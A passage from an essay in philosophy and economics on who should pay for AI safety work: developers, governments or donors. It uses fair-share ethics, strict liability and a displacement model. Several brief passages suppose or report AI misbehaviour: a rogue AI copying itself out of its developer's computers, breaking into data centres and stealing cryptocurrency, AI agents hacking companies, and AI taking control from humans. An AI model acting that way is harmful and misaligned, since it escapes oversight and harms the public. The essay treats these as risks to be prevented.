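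Contractualists, who judge actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about this case. Some consider each person's complaint before anyone is hurt. At that point each person faces only a tiny risk, while travellers would lose a lot if nobody could fly, so flying is allowed. Others consider the complaint that somebody will predictably have afterwards. A lost arm is much worse than a missed flight, so flying seems to be forbidden. That is hard to believe, but Endörfer argues that the first view cannot explain why Jeb should receive compensation for his arm and not merely for a one-in-a-million chance of losing it.

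Rahul Kumar, the philosopher from whom Endörfer takes Jeb's case, would permit flying provided that airlines take due care and anyone hit by debris has a claim to compensation. If these conditions are right, an activity's benefits do not remove the duty to pay for its safety. The value of air travel doesn't excuse an airline from maintaining its planes, because passengers could have had the same flights with maintenance. Similarly, the benefits of AI could justify whatever risk remains after reasonable safety work, but not the additional risk of leaving that work undone.

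A developer might answer that safety work delays the benefits of AI, and people could die waiting for a medicine that arrives a year late. Gan's model supports this answer, since in it safety research competes with customers and capability research for computing power. A common test in American negligence law, named after the judge Learned Hand, faults someone who omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose that $100 million of research would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, preventing an expected $1 billion of harm. Under this test, a developer should pay for the research unless the delay cost society more than $900 million. Oberdiek thinks such balancing is too crude a guide to right and wrong. But even the Hand test, which gives full weight to the benefits of AI, excuses a developer only from particular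 precautions that cost too much.

Kumar's compensation condition is harder to meet. A developer can compensate a company that its agents have hacked, but it could not compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends the principle that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what could realistically be repaired. Applied strictly, this principle might imply that developers should not build the most dangerous systems at all. On a milder reading, a developer that cannot promise to repair the damage is obliged to do more to prevent it than one that can.

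### Can developers subtract the good they do?

Even if the benefits don't excuse developers from paying, they might reduce the amount developers owe. In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) consider this possibility for greenhouse gases, which harm most people but help a few, such as some farmers in cold countries. They think emitters deserve credit for the help, but only after compensating the people they harmed. They call this rule "Polluter Pays, Then Receives".

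Suppose a company's emissions cost some farmers 80 and give others an unearned gain of 30. If the company could subtract the gain, it would pay the first group 50 and leave them 30 short. Under Mintz-Woo and Leroux's rule, it pays them the full 80 and may then collect 30 from the farmers who gained. The company is out of pocket by 50 either way, but in the second case nobody has to bear a loss because strangers were lucky. (The rule takes only what farmers would have gained without changing what they did. A winemaker who plants new vines to suit the warmer weather may keep the extra profit.)

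If the company refuses to compensate the people it harmed, it forfeits its claim, and the lucky farmers should give their 30 to the losers instead. If the company is willing but can afford only 50, the farmers' 30 covers the rest.

By analogy, a developer could not use faster medical research to justify underspending on safety. It would have to cover the cost of the danger first, and would have no claim to a reward if it refused. Even a developer that did cover the cost could claim less than it might think, because the rule concerns benefits to third parties, and much of AI's benefit goes to customers, who have already paid for it.

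Mintz-Woo and Leroux assume that emitting is permissible but that it is wrong to leave others to bear the cost. Their assumption suggests a more modest first step for the argument, that developers may build advanced AI as long as they pay to make it safe. Someone enthusiastic about AI could accept that. If training a certain model were wrong in itself, however, society might have good reason not to reward the developer at all.

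### "Somebody else would build it"

If one developer closed, its customers and researchers would probably move to its rivals, and the public might face about the same danger. A developer could conclude that it adds almost nothing to the risk and therefore owes very little of the cost of safety.

A polluter can be one of the causes of a harm even if the harm would have happened without it. If two mills on a river each dump enough waste to kill all the fish, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died without its waste. But if that excused one mill, it would excuse both, and the fishermen would have no claim against anyone.

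The reply that someone else would have built the system is more persuasive as a reason for a developer to stay in business than as a reason not to pay. If leaving the industry would achieve nothing, a developer may have no duty to leave. But a rival that took its place would also owe the cost of safety, so the reply does not show that the developer is excused from paying it. Paying does put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors don't pay, which is a reason to make them all pay.

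### The careful developer

A company that is safer than its rivals could give a better reply, that it reduces risk instead of imposing it. If it wins customers from a reckless competitor and develops safety methods that others copy, the world may be less dangerous because it exists.

If a drunk man is about to drive a lorry through a village, and a sober stranger takes the wheel because she has no other way to stop him, she makes the village safer. It would be odd to accuse her of wrongfully endangering it, but she should still check the brakes if she can. Similarly, being the most careful developer could justify staying in business, but not skipping affordable precautions. Money the developer has already spent on safety should count towards what it owes.

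It is also hard to know whether a developer lowers the total risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and by competing well it may have pushed its rivals to move faster. It also has a commercial interest in believing that it is the careful one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposals for regulation on the assumption that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, though it also assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices.

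Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. Some risk assessments consider a model's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Suppose each new model adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and each developer considers one point acceptable. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points, although every developer passed its own test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to measure this accumulated risk across the industry as an unsolved problem.

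### Paying without doing wrong

Even if all these replies succeed and developers do nothing wrong, they could still owe money. Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even if he should not have acted differently. A company that blasts rock for a new road may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall despite taking every precaution. Simons lists abnormally dangerous activities, animals and manufacturing defects among the areas where tort law imposes strict liability, and notes that some scholars think moral responsibility can also be strict.

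Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, has also distinguished paying for a problem from being responsible for solving it. Pringle reported Leahy's view that oil companies are not responsible for solving climate change, but that governments should stop them from causing it "or at least make them pay to clean it up".

Strict liability normally concerns compensation after harm, while AI safety funding is for prevention. But under the OECD's 1989 text, operators of dangerous sites must pay for precautions even if they have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a builder who digs a trench across a pavement has to cover it because he dug it, even though digging it wasn't wrong.

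Causation alone would be too broad a basis for charging people, since every driver would then owe something to every pedestrian. Limiting the charge to unusually dangerous activities avoids this, and developers themselves describe advanced AI that way. The case that developers should pay is therefore stronger than the case that they are wrongdoers. Without the accusation of wrongdoing, however, Shue's claim that victims of unfair treatment may demand extra from the person responsible would no longer apply. The objection to donors paying for safety would also sound weaker, because they would be subsidising a dangerous business rather than a wrong.

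### Dividing a bill of 100

How much each party owes also depends on whether the duty rests on causation or on fault. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a year of prevention costs 100, and three developers, a chip supplier and the users of AI all contribute to the risk. Developer A is large and careful, B is smaller and less careful, and C is small and reckless. The supplier sells chips to all three and asks few questions, and the users behave reasonably.

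| Party | Share by causal contribution | Fault (0–10) | Contribution × fault | Share by fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Developer B | 20 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Developer C | 10 | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| Chip supplier | 20 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Users | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 200 | 100 |

If the bill is divided by causal contribution alone, A pays the most because it is the biggest. The second method multiplies each party's contribution by its fault and divides the bill in proportion to the results. A's share falls by half, C's rises from 10 to 40, and the users pay nothing. This method rewards care, and gives some weight to the careful developer's reply without excusing that developer entirely. Together, the developers pay 70 under the first method and 90 under the second.

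Both methods depend on contestable judgements. None of the three developers could have trained its models without chips, so one could argue that the supplier's causal contribution is as large as theirs. Using each company's share of computing power would be simpler, but it would understate the contribution of a small company with a very dangerous model. Fault is just as hard to score. If the supplier deserved a 5 instead of a 1 because it knew that C was reckless, it would owe about 36, more than any developer.

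The fault method also fails if nobody is at fault. Every score would be zero, so nobody would owe anything, but someone would still have to pay the 100. A sensible rule might therefore start with causal contributions and adjust them for any fault.

C might refuse to pay its 40. Mintz-Woo and Leroux compare their rule with joint and several liability, which tort law uses in similar cases. It lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who may then recover part of it from the others according to their responsibility. If prevention worked the same way, A and B would have to cover C's 40 and then pursue C for the money.

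## If developers do not pay, must others pay in their place?

A and B might have to cover C's 40 because they also helped to create the risk. Donors and taxpayers did not, so any duty they have to pay needs a different basis. When people do more than their share because others have not done theirs, philosophers call it "taking up the slack". They have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly using examples of famine relief and drowning children.

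### Shares of a rescue

Peter Singer thinks people must take up the slack when others don't give their share. In 1972 he argued that affluent people should give to famine relief until giving more would leave them worse off than those they are helping. If everyone who could afford it gave £5, nobody would need to give more, so a conscientious donor may ask why she should pay extra to make up for other people's meanness. According to Finley (2023) in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Singer answers that the others' failure is unfortunate, but she will still prevent more suffering by giving more than £5.

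Liam Murphy disagrees. He thinks nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part ("full compliance"). Stephanie Collins, in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, quotes him as saying that "your responsibility remains your responsibility, it does not become mine". Murphy limits how much a person must give up, but she may still have to change what she does when others don't do their part. A discussion on the blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) gives the example of Bob, who needs two doses of a medicine from two people and would only get sick from one. If one person refuses, the other should not give Bob a single dose, but on Murphy's view she may have to make some other sacrifice of about the same size.

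David Miller takes a middle position in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. When several people could carry out a rescue, he thinks they share the duty until a fair procedure divides it. Each then owes her part as a matter of justice, meaning that the victim has a right to the help and others may use reasonable force to obtain it. For example, someone who cannot swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he saves a drowning bather. Justice does not require anyone to do more than her part. She may have a humanitarian duty to do more, but nobody may force her to perform it.

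Collins also reports an example from Miller in which one person causes the harm. Bert steals Anne's money and runs away, and Miller finds it bizarre to say that Charles must compensate her. The example is persuasive partly because Anne has lost only money. If Bert had pushed her into a river, Charles could hardly refuse to save her on the grounds that it was Bert's responsibility.

### Unfair, but still a duty

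Several philosophers accept that it is unfair to have to do other people's share, but still think there is a duty to do it. Anja Karnein separates what a rescuer owes the person in danger from how other rescuers treat that rescuer. If a lazy swimmer leaves all the work to a conscientious one, she has a complaint against him, but the drowning child has not wronged her. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* adds that if it is unfair for a donor to pay more because others do not pay, it is far more unfair for someone in desperate need to go without help for the same reason.

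Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues against the idea that each person's share stays fixed whatever others do. Suppose ten adults are standing by a lake where ten children are drowning, so each adult's share is to save one child. One adult then saves all ten with no noticeable effort. If shares stayed fixed, each of the other nine would still have a duty to save a child, although no children were left in the water. The nine might owe the rescuer compensation, but that would be a debt to the rescuer, whereas their original duty was to the children. Stemplowska concludes that a person's duty depends on what remains to be done, so it can grow when others do too little.

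Stemplowska limits her argument to people in dire need. She doubts that lecturers must mark the exams a colleague has neglected, or that parents must do one another's share of tidying up after a school event. Severe harm from AI is more like the children drowning in the lake than the neglected exams, but unlike the drowning, it may never happen. How much a bystander owes should therefore depend on how likely the harm is and how far her money would reduce it.

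Keith Horton gives the unfairness more weight. According to Finley, Horton thinks that a person's objection to doing more than her share grows with how much extra she has to do, and that past a certain level of sacrifice, this objection and the extra burden count against the duty itself. Karnein would instead count the unfairness against the defaulters, for example when working out what they owe to the people who stepped in. Finley is inclined to agree with Karnein. The disagreement between Horton and Karnein could matter a great deal if developers left most of the work undone, but would matter little if the gap were small.

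### Three drowning children

Finley argues that people who don't do their fair share wrong both the people they fail to rescue and those who do more to make up for it. In one of Finley's examples, three children are drowning and two adults could help. One is a strong swimmer who could save two children as easily as the other could save one, so his fair share is two and hers is one. He does nothing. She saves two with tremendous effort, and the third drowns.

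According to Finley, only the strong swimmer wronged the child who drowned, because the other adult did all she could. He also wronged one of the survivors, since he ignored his duty to save two children, and he treated the other adult unfairly by leaving part of his work to her. If she had stopped after saving one child, however, both adults would have wronged both of the remaining children, because he could have saved both and she could have saved either one.

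Murphy and Miller are therefore right that the strong swimmer keeps his responsibility, but it doesn't follow that the weaker swimmer has no further responsibility of her own. Two people can be responsible for saving the same child. Finley traces the confusion to two meanings of "expect". We expect the strong swimmer to save two children in the sense that he ought to, but we may also expect, in the sense of predict, that he will save none. What he ought to do determines his own duty, and what he will actually do determines how much is left for her. (L. J. Cohen's worry that such a duty tempts people to default is a separate matter.)

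Defaulters can also try to use one another's default as an excuse. Finley imagines six drowning children and three equally good swimmers, each of whom could easily save two children and could save three at most. One swimmer saves two and then, seeing that Jones and Smith will not help, saves a third. Jones says she added nothing to his burden, because even if she had helped, Smith's absence would have left three children for each of them. Smith can say the same about Jones. Finley replies that neither was willing to do what was needed, and that their failures together created the extra work. The same reply would apply to two developers that each underpaid for safety and each argued that donors would have had to give as much as they could anyway because of the other's default.

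### When one party created the danger

None of the swimmers pushed a child into the water. Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) considers cases in which many agents share responsibility for averting a harm and can divide it fairly, such as countries with fishing quotas. Stemplowska likewise sets aside people who created the danger, treating their duties as a matter of corrective justice, which concerns righting one's own wrongs. If developers created the risk from AI and owe the full cost of reducing it, bystanders start with no share of that cost.

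Suppose a year of prevention costs 100 and a single developer owes all of it but pays only 40. Suppose also that bystanders could together contribute 25 before the sacrifice became unreasonable. The table shows how much the bystanders would owe on different views.

| View | What bystanders owe of the missing 60 | Left unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 0 | 60 |
| Miller | 0 as a matter of justice, perhaps more as a humanitarian duty | Up to 60 |
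| Duty of rescue limited to reasonable cost | 25 | 35 |
| The same duty with Horton's adjustment | Possibly less than 25 | 35 or more |
| Singer | Up to 60 | Possibly 0 |

On Murphy's view, bystanders must pay nothing, because they would have paid nothing if the developer had paid its 100. On Singer's view, they could have to pay the whole 60, provided that they would not give up anything of comparable importance and the money would not do more good elsewhere. Miller also arrives at zero, but he has an additional reason. He thinks the strict duty of rescue normally arises when the rescuer is physically close to the victim, and a donor may never meet the people a future AI-enabled attack would hurt.

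Whichever view is correct, the developer still owes the 60 it has not paid. If bystanders contribute 25, the developer owes the remaining 35 for prevention and, if Karnein is right about compensation, also owes the bystanders 25.

Murphy's view that others owe nothing extra also allows more charitable funding than it seems to. His limit applies to a person's total sacrifice, so a foundation that would owe 20 to good causes under full compliance still owes 20 when a developer defaults. It could spend that 20 on AI safety if this were the best use of the money. Much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from people who already give away large sums. Under Murphy's view, they could still make these grants, but developers' failure to pay would not require them to give more in total.

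### Is zero a believable answer?

A reader's comment under *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* applies Murphy's view to German citizens during the Holocaust. If everyone had complied with their duties, Hitler would have given up his aim of destroying the Jews, and citizens would have had to sacrifice almost nothing to prevent the murders. Murphy's view therefore seems to imply that citizens owed almost no sacrifice even though Hitler did not give up that aim, but most people think they owed at least some.

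Ordinary cases support the same conclusion. As Stemplowska argues, people can have a duty to help children orphaned by murder, just as they can for children orphaned by natural causes. Otherwise only the wrongdoers would ever have to help victims of theft, aggression or exploitation. For the same reason, the passer-by with a spare board should cover the builder's trench.

Stemplowska notes that Murphy allows for a different response to one-off rescues. That might resolve the trench example, but AI safety needs money every year. Murphy also has to choose when to set everyone's share. Stemplowska argues that any such moment is arbitrary, because many of the dangers that exist by then result from earlier wrongdoing.

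For AI, the choice of moment could greatly change the answer. While the developer is solvent, full compliance means that it pays 100 and bystanders pay nothing. If it goes bankrupt, it can no longer pay, and the bystanders would have to divide the cost among themselves. They could therefore owe nothing on Monday, when a rich developer refuses to pay, and a good deal on Tuesday, after it collapses, even though the public would face the same danger on both days. This makes it hard to believe that a developer's refusal cancels everyone else's duty to protect the public at reasonable cost.

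The resistance to Singer may still be partly right. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) argues that very demanding moral views trouble people because of how much they make each person responsible for, not because of the size or unfairness of the sacrifice. A wealthy foundation could easily afford the missing 60 and still object to being held responsible for everything that AI companies leave undone. Limiting how much the foundation must give would not meet this objection, but a rule about who must act before it does would come closer.

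### Are the bystanders really bystanders?

Donors and taxpayers would be among the victims of a global AI catastrophe, whereas an adult beside a pond is in no danger of drowning. Michael Ridge has argued that when some people fail to do their share, rescuers and the people awaiting rescue should split the burden left over. Finley rejects this because it imposes a duty to help on people who are themselves entitled to help.

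If Finley is right, a donor who pays to reduce the danger to herself is like a woman living beside a badly run chemical plant who buys a gas mask. She has a good reason to buy it, but she does not owe anyone the money and has a strong complaint against the plant's owner.

This covers only a tiny part of what the donor's money achieves, since she is one of about eight billion people in danger. Towards the rest of them she is still in the position of a rescuer. Being at risk therefore gives her an additional reason to pay and an additional complaint against the developer, but leaves her duty to others much as it was. For smaller dangers, such as an attack on a hospital in another country, she is simply a bystander. (A donor who owns shares in a developer may not be a bystander for a quite different reason, which is that she profits from the risk.)

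### When no company owes the whole cost

Sometimes no one has clearly defaulted. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The official inquiry blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than any individual. Collins calls this kind of case a "collective duty gap", where a group has caused a harm that someone ought to remedy, but no member did enough harm to owe the remedy. Climate change has a similar gap, because each driver's emissions make almost no difference.

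A company can make decisions and therefore have duties, so a developer that skips its safety tests does not leave this kind of gap. But a gap could arise from the risk that builds up across the industry over many releases. If each release is reasonable on its own, no company clearly has a duty to pay for reducing the total risk.

Collins argues that a loose group without its own way of making decisions cannot act, and so cannot have a duty to act. On this view, the AI industry as a whole cannot owe the money, and neither can "the affluent" or "bystanders". Affluent people and bystanders therefore have no group duty to divide into fair shares, and Collins thinks the only question for each of them is how much morality can demand of her as an individual. This is another reason to doubt Murphy's conclusion that others owe nothing, because it starts from each person's share of a collective duty.

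Collins fills some of these gaps by appealing to commitments. If two people commit to each other to cut their emissions, and one of them causes harm while making a reasonable effort to cut theirs, the other should help to put it right. Collins compares this to insurance that does not cover recklessness. If one of them carelessly runs over a child while cycling to work, the other owes nothing. Developers that had committed to one another to build AI safely might similarly owe part of the cost of an accident that one of them could not have avoided by taking care, but they would not have to pay if that developer had ignored the danger.

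Collins also denies that money or good fortune is enough to make an outsider liable. Even if Qantas had been far richer than Air New Zealand and had gained passengers because of the crash, it would not have owed financial support to the victims' families. Likewise, a foundation does not become liable for developers' accidents by being rich, although it may have a duty of rescue while people are in danger.

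### Making the developer pay first

Shue, whose rule about cleaning up one's own mess supports charging developers, also explains how others can acquire duties when the polluter refuses. In his work on human rights, he distinguishes the duties not to deprive people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived, and to aid those who have been. Duties that fall on others when the main duty-holder fails are called default duties. Without them, a right would give people little security, because it would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever was most likely to violate it.

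A person can fulfil a default duty without doing the defaulter's work herself. The passer-by could cover the trench, or she could fetch the builder and make him cover it. If she fetches him, she performs a second-order duty, which is a duty to get somebody else to do what he ought to do.

Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, considers such duties among six possible responses when some people fail to do their part on climate change. The others can:

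- settle for a less ambitious target;
- do more themselves;
- accept policies that unjustly burden third parties;
- let victims impose burdens on the defaulters that would normally be wrong;
- compromise other moral ideals, such as protecting a beautiful valley from a dam;
- change incentives so that fewer people default in future.

If AI developers do not pay for safety, the options include living with more danger, having donors pay, and changing the law so that developers pay. Caney points out that when somebody defaults on a duty, someone else suffers an injustice, because either the victims get less protection than they are entitled to or others bear more than their share. Changing developers' incentives is attractive because it can make them less likely to default.

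Caney thinks how people should respond depends on their means and their power. It would be implausible to tell a Bangladeshi villager, unlike a wealthy American, to cut her emissions further. Students can press their university to sell its fossil-fuel shares, and lawyers can bring climate cases. Caney also suggests that campaign groups publish league tables of governments' climate performance. A foundation could pay for a similar ranking of AI developers, especially if developers began to disclose how much computing power they devote to safety.

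Spending on second-order duties can achieve more than spending on safety directly. Suppose a foundation has 5 to spend. It could buy 5 of prevention, or it could fund a campaign to make the developer pay the missing 60. If both kinds of money are equally useful, the campaign is the better choice when its chance of success is above 5 in 60, or about 8%. (How developers could be made to pay is a large subject in itself.)

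The calculation assumes that the campaign would succeed in time. The passer-by should fetch the builder if the street is empty and he lives next door, but she should cover the trench first if someone is about to fall in. Similarly, a donor who expects dangerous AI soon should fund safety work first. But if there is time, a donor who never tries to make developers pay is neglecting what may be the cheapest way to protect people.

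### What can donors claim back?

A donor who pays for a developer's safety work has a moral claim to repayment, just as the passer-by could charge the builder for her board. The developer no longer needs to do that work, but it owes whoever did it. The donor may also bear the burden of trying to make the developer pay. Finley considers even having to complain about defaulters unfair and avoidable.

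Donors can claim back only what they spend on work that the developer owed. If they spend 25 on tests and research that belong to the original 100, they can ask for 25 back. They cannot charge the developer for another 10 spent on a study that goes beyond what reasonable prevention requires.

A developer might answer that nobody asked the donors to pay. This answer is weak if the donors had a duty to protect people whom the developer had left in danger, but stronger if they were merely being generous. Murphy's view requires the least of donors beforehand, so it might leave them with a weaker claim against the developer afterwards.

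A developer also could not settle the debt by giving the same amount to a good cause of its choice. Finley imagines Italy rescuing migrants at sea, Bulgaria rescuing others at its land border, and France doing nothing. Italy complains, and France responds by helping Bulgaria. Finley thinks this answers Italy's complaint, even though Italy has as much work as before, because France was free to choose which rescue to join. A developer has no such freedom with its own risk, and a gift to a children's hospital would reduce neither the danger nor the debt.

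Donors could still waive the claim, for example, or ask the developer to spend the 25 on further safety work.

### Where do governments stand?

Governments come between developers and donors in the order of duty, mainly because they can make developers pay and foundations cannot.

This power also affects how much governments owe when they do not use it. Stemplowska discusses David Owen's argument that states have a collective duty to set up ways to enforce one another's duties to refugees. If they fail, each state may have to do more than its original share. Stemplowska agrees that states should set up enforcement, but thinks the refugees' dire need is probably enough to explain the duty to do more. On Owen's reasoning, a government that could have charged developers but chose not to would owe more of the shortfall than a foundation that never had the power. The government would still have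 to act on Stemplowska's view, because people were in danger.

A government can also spread the cost over millions of taxpayers, so nobody pays much, and recover the money from developers later. In the example, the government should first try to make the developer pay the missing 60. If that takes too long, it could cover 35 itself while donors covered the 25 they could reasonably afford. A later levy that raised 60 would repay both.

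This order does not entitle donors to wait while people are in danger. If a government refuses to act, others have to do more, just as they did when the developer refused. Not every government can charge every developer, either. A country that hosts no large AI company may have little power over the companies that endanger its citizens, which puts it in much the same position as a donor.

Taxpayers could reasonably resent paying for safety after their government had chosen not to make developers pay. Stemplowska considers a similar complaint from a state that has taken its fair share of refugees and is pressured to take more by a state that has taken hardly any. Owen and Matthias Hoesch think the fair state may resist some of this pressure, at least when it comes from international institutions. Stemplowska thinks it may not, because it would be failing the refugees, but that it can claim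 compensation from the other state for both the extra work and the coercion. If she is right, taxpayers would have to pay for AI safety when lives depended on it, and could then hold both the developer and the government to account.

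## Does charitable safety spending let developers spend less?

It may be unfair for donors to pay what a developer owes, regardless of how the developer responds. Donors may also worry that the developer will respond by spending less on safety than it otherwise would. This worry applies even if the developer has done nothing wrong, because donors would still get less safety than they paid for.

Economists call the general problem moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A fully insured driver, for example, may park on a riskier street. The OECD's rule against subsidising polluters guards against a similar problem.

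### The displacement rate

The displacement rate, d, is how much another payer cuts its own spending on the same work for each dollar donated. If donors give G dollars, the other payer cuts its spending by d × G, and total spending rises by (1 − d) × G.

Suppose a developer cuts its own safety spending by 40 cents for every dollar donors give to safety research (d = 0.4). A $10 million gift then adds $6 million of safety work and frees $4 million for the developer to use as it likes. Each additional dollar of safety work costs the donors about $1.67.

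If d is 0, developers don't cut their own safety spending and the whole gift is additional. If d is 1, they cut it by the full amount of the gift, so the donors have only changed who pays. The rate can also be negative, when a gift attracts other money. Coefficient Giving's claim that a new donor's dollar can let Good Ventures give about another dollar implies a d of about −1, although Good Ventures is a foundation, not a developer.

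Displacement is hard to see because we don't observe what the developer would have spent without the gift. A developer might have planned to raise its safety budget from $100 million to $130 million, then raised it to only $126 million because of a $10 million gift. The gift displaced $4 million of the developer's own spending, so d is 0.4, even though the budget grew by 26%. Growth in safety budgets therefore doesn't rule out displacement.

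A published result can also displace spending at several companies at once. If a $1 million study saves three developers $500,000 each, d is 1.5, and total safety spending falls. But all three now have a result that each would have had to discover separately, so d overstates the loss when a gift prevents duplicate work.

### How a gift could reduce a developer's effort

The simplest way charitable spending can let developers spend less is by funding research they would otherwise have bought themselves. A company whose customers complain that its AI deleted their files will pay its own staff to find a fix. If a charity publishes the fix first, those staff can work on something else. This can happen only with work that the company wanted.

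The money that a gift frees may then go towards making models more capable. The sums are small compared with what developers earn. The $4 million in the example equals about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. However, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a reason to think that extra resources could do harm. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A developer's safety is

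s = A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^−θ

and its performance is a constant times (performance computing)^β. Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means a four-in-five chance. A is how productive safety work is, α and β are how strongly safety and performance respond to computing, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. The extra safety computing multiplies s by about 1.41. The extra performance computing also multiplies performance by about 1.41, which divides s by about 1.68 if θ is 1.5. Overall, s falls by 16%, even though the developer has doubled its spending on safety. If θ were only 0.5, s would rise by 19%.

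In the model, when identical developers compete, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. A small subsidy to one developer can also increase the risk. A huge one makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. These results are about cheaper computing, not donated research, which would presumably raise A as well. But they suggest that the money a gift frees up could do harm even if the developer spends part of it on safety.

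Charities can also lend a developer credibility. When OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it gained respected investigators it could cite to critics. A regulator who sees such outsiders at work may ask less of the company itself. But outsiders who are free to publish what they find can also embarrass the company, which could increase the pressure on it.

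### When fewer accidents mean less pressure

A gift may also prevent accidents that would have alarmed the public. This possibility is part of a broader argument that two equilibria determine how much safety work happens. The Hugging Face break-in has made that argument more pressing. An equilibrium is a level to which something tends to return after being disturbed. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and a guest plugs in an electric heater, the boiler burns less gas and the temperature stays the same.

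In the first equilibrium, which is commercial, a developer buys safety work until another dollar of it would bring in less than a dollar's worth of sales, trust or avoided trouble. Suppose it wants 100 units of reliability research. If donors supply 20, it buys 80, and the total is still 100. Each donated unit replaces one the developer would have bought, so d is 1 unless donors supply more than 100 units.

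The second equilibrium concerns awareness of risk. Poor safety leads to visible AI failures, which prompt companies, voters and governments to demand more safety. That demand fades when failures are rare, so donors who prevent visible failures also reduce the pressure for more spending and regulation. This could cancel out the benefit of a grant even if no company would have done the same work.

On this view, donors achieve most by changing the thermostat's setting, for example by funding policy advocacy, ways to verify an international treaty, or ambitious research that no company is likely to produce within months. They achieve least by funding work that resembles what companies already do, especially now that the break-in has given developers stronger commercial reasons to do it themselves. Before the break-in, developers had little commercial reason to do work relevant to a catastrophe,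 so donors probably displaced little of it.

The argument has exceptions. Some developers may spend more on preventing catastrophe than their commercial interests require. Safety researchers who care about catastrophe may also achieve more on the same budget than colleagues who only want good test scores. And the second equilibrium exists only while failures remain survivable. Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to take control from humans altogether, but once they can, poor safety might lead to a takeover without warning, so strong safeguards inside companies would become essential.

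A more troubling implication is that donors should welcome warning signs, and perhaps avoid funding work that would prevent them. For example, a rogue AI system might copy itself out of its developer's computers, break into data centres and steal cryptocurrency before eventually being contained. Such an event might lead to a treaty that years of advocacy could not achieve.

Even so, a passer-by who notices the builder's trench should not leave it uncovered in the hope that someone's broken leg will lead the council to regulate builders. The victims would not have agreed to be used this way. Nobody can choose the size of an AI accident in advance or be sure of containing it. The political benefit is also uncertain, since a government might pass a hasty law that misses the real danger, or the public might get used to accidents.

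A warning can come before anyone is harmed. A test before release can show that a model is able to break into a hospital's computers, and a developer can report an escape attempt that its safeguards stopped. Donors who accept the rest of the argument could pay to make such failures visible rather than rely on accidents as warnings.

### Relying on the rescuer

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, in which a charitable person's help may discourage the recipient from supporting himself. Buchanan distinguished an active dilemma, in which the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, from a passive one, in which the Samaritan prefers to help only if the recipient makes no effort.

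The passive dilemma fits AI safety better because many donors would rather spend their money elsewhere if developers paid for safety. The table below applies it to one donor and one developer and ranks the outcomes for each from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Developer pays | Developer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Donor does not pay | Donor 4, developer 2 | Donor 1, developer 1 |
| Donor pays | Donor 3, developer 3 | Donor 2, developer 4 |

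The developer prefers to pay for safety work if it is sure the donor won't, perhaps because an accident would ruin the company, but not if it is sure the donor will. The donor also prefers to pay only if the developer doesn't. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where only the developer pays and one where only the donor does, and each side has an incentive to convince the other that it will never pay.

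According to ProMarket, an economics website, Buchanan's dilemma is partly about the "strategic courage" a Samaritan needs to refuse help now so that the recipient behaves differently later. In Buchanan's setting, the refusal hurts the person who could have made an effort, but with AI it would hurt members of the public who have no control over what the developer does.

The dilemma also depends on the developer preferring to pay for safety work over leaving it undone. If the developer would leave the work undone rather than pay, the donor's money displaces no developer spending, and the donor's refusal only increases the danger.

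*Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) presents a model in which poor people may go without insurance because they expect charity to rescue them after a loss. The government can prevent this by giving them insurance instead of money. Donors to AI safety often give research or tests instead of money, so a developer cannot spend the gift on something else. But a free test can still replace one the developer would have bought.

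The philosopher L. J. Cohen raised a similar concern when he argued against a duty to take up the slack for others. If everyone knows that conscientious people will make up any shortfall, a person tempted to withhold his share can tell himself that "the ultimate outcome would be the same". Still, according to Pomona College's *Cohen outline*, a set of teaching notes, he thought people should sometimes do a bit more than their fair share, but without an open-ended commitment.

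Finley replies that a defaulter keeps his original duty, so he cannot be tempted by the thought that defaulting isn't wrong. Finley admits that he has no answer if Cohen's point is purely psychological, and refers to Michael Ridge's argument against Cohen's claim about perverse incentives. Ridge's proposal that rescuers and victims should split the remaining burden might also reduce the temptation, because defaulters could no longer assume that the outcome would be the same if they defaulted.

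Developers are tempted to spend less on safety mostly for financial reasons, so Finley's moral reply may not change their behaviour. Only evidence can settle whether they actually spend less.

### Evidence from health aid

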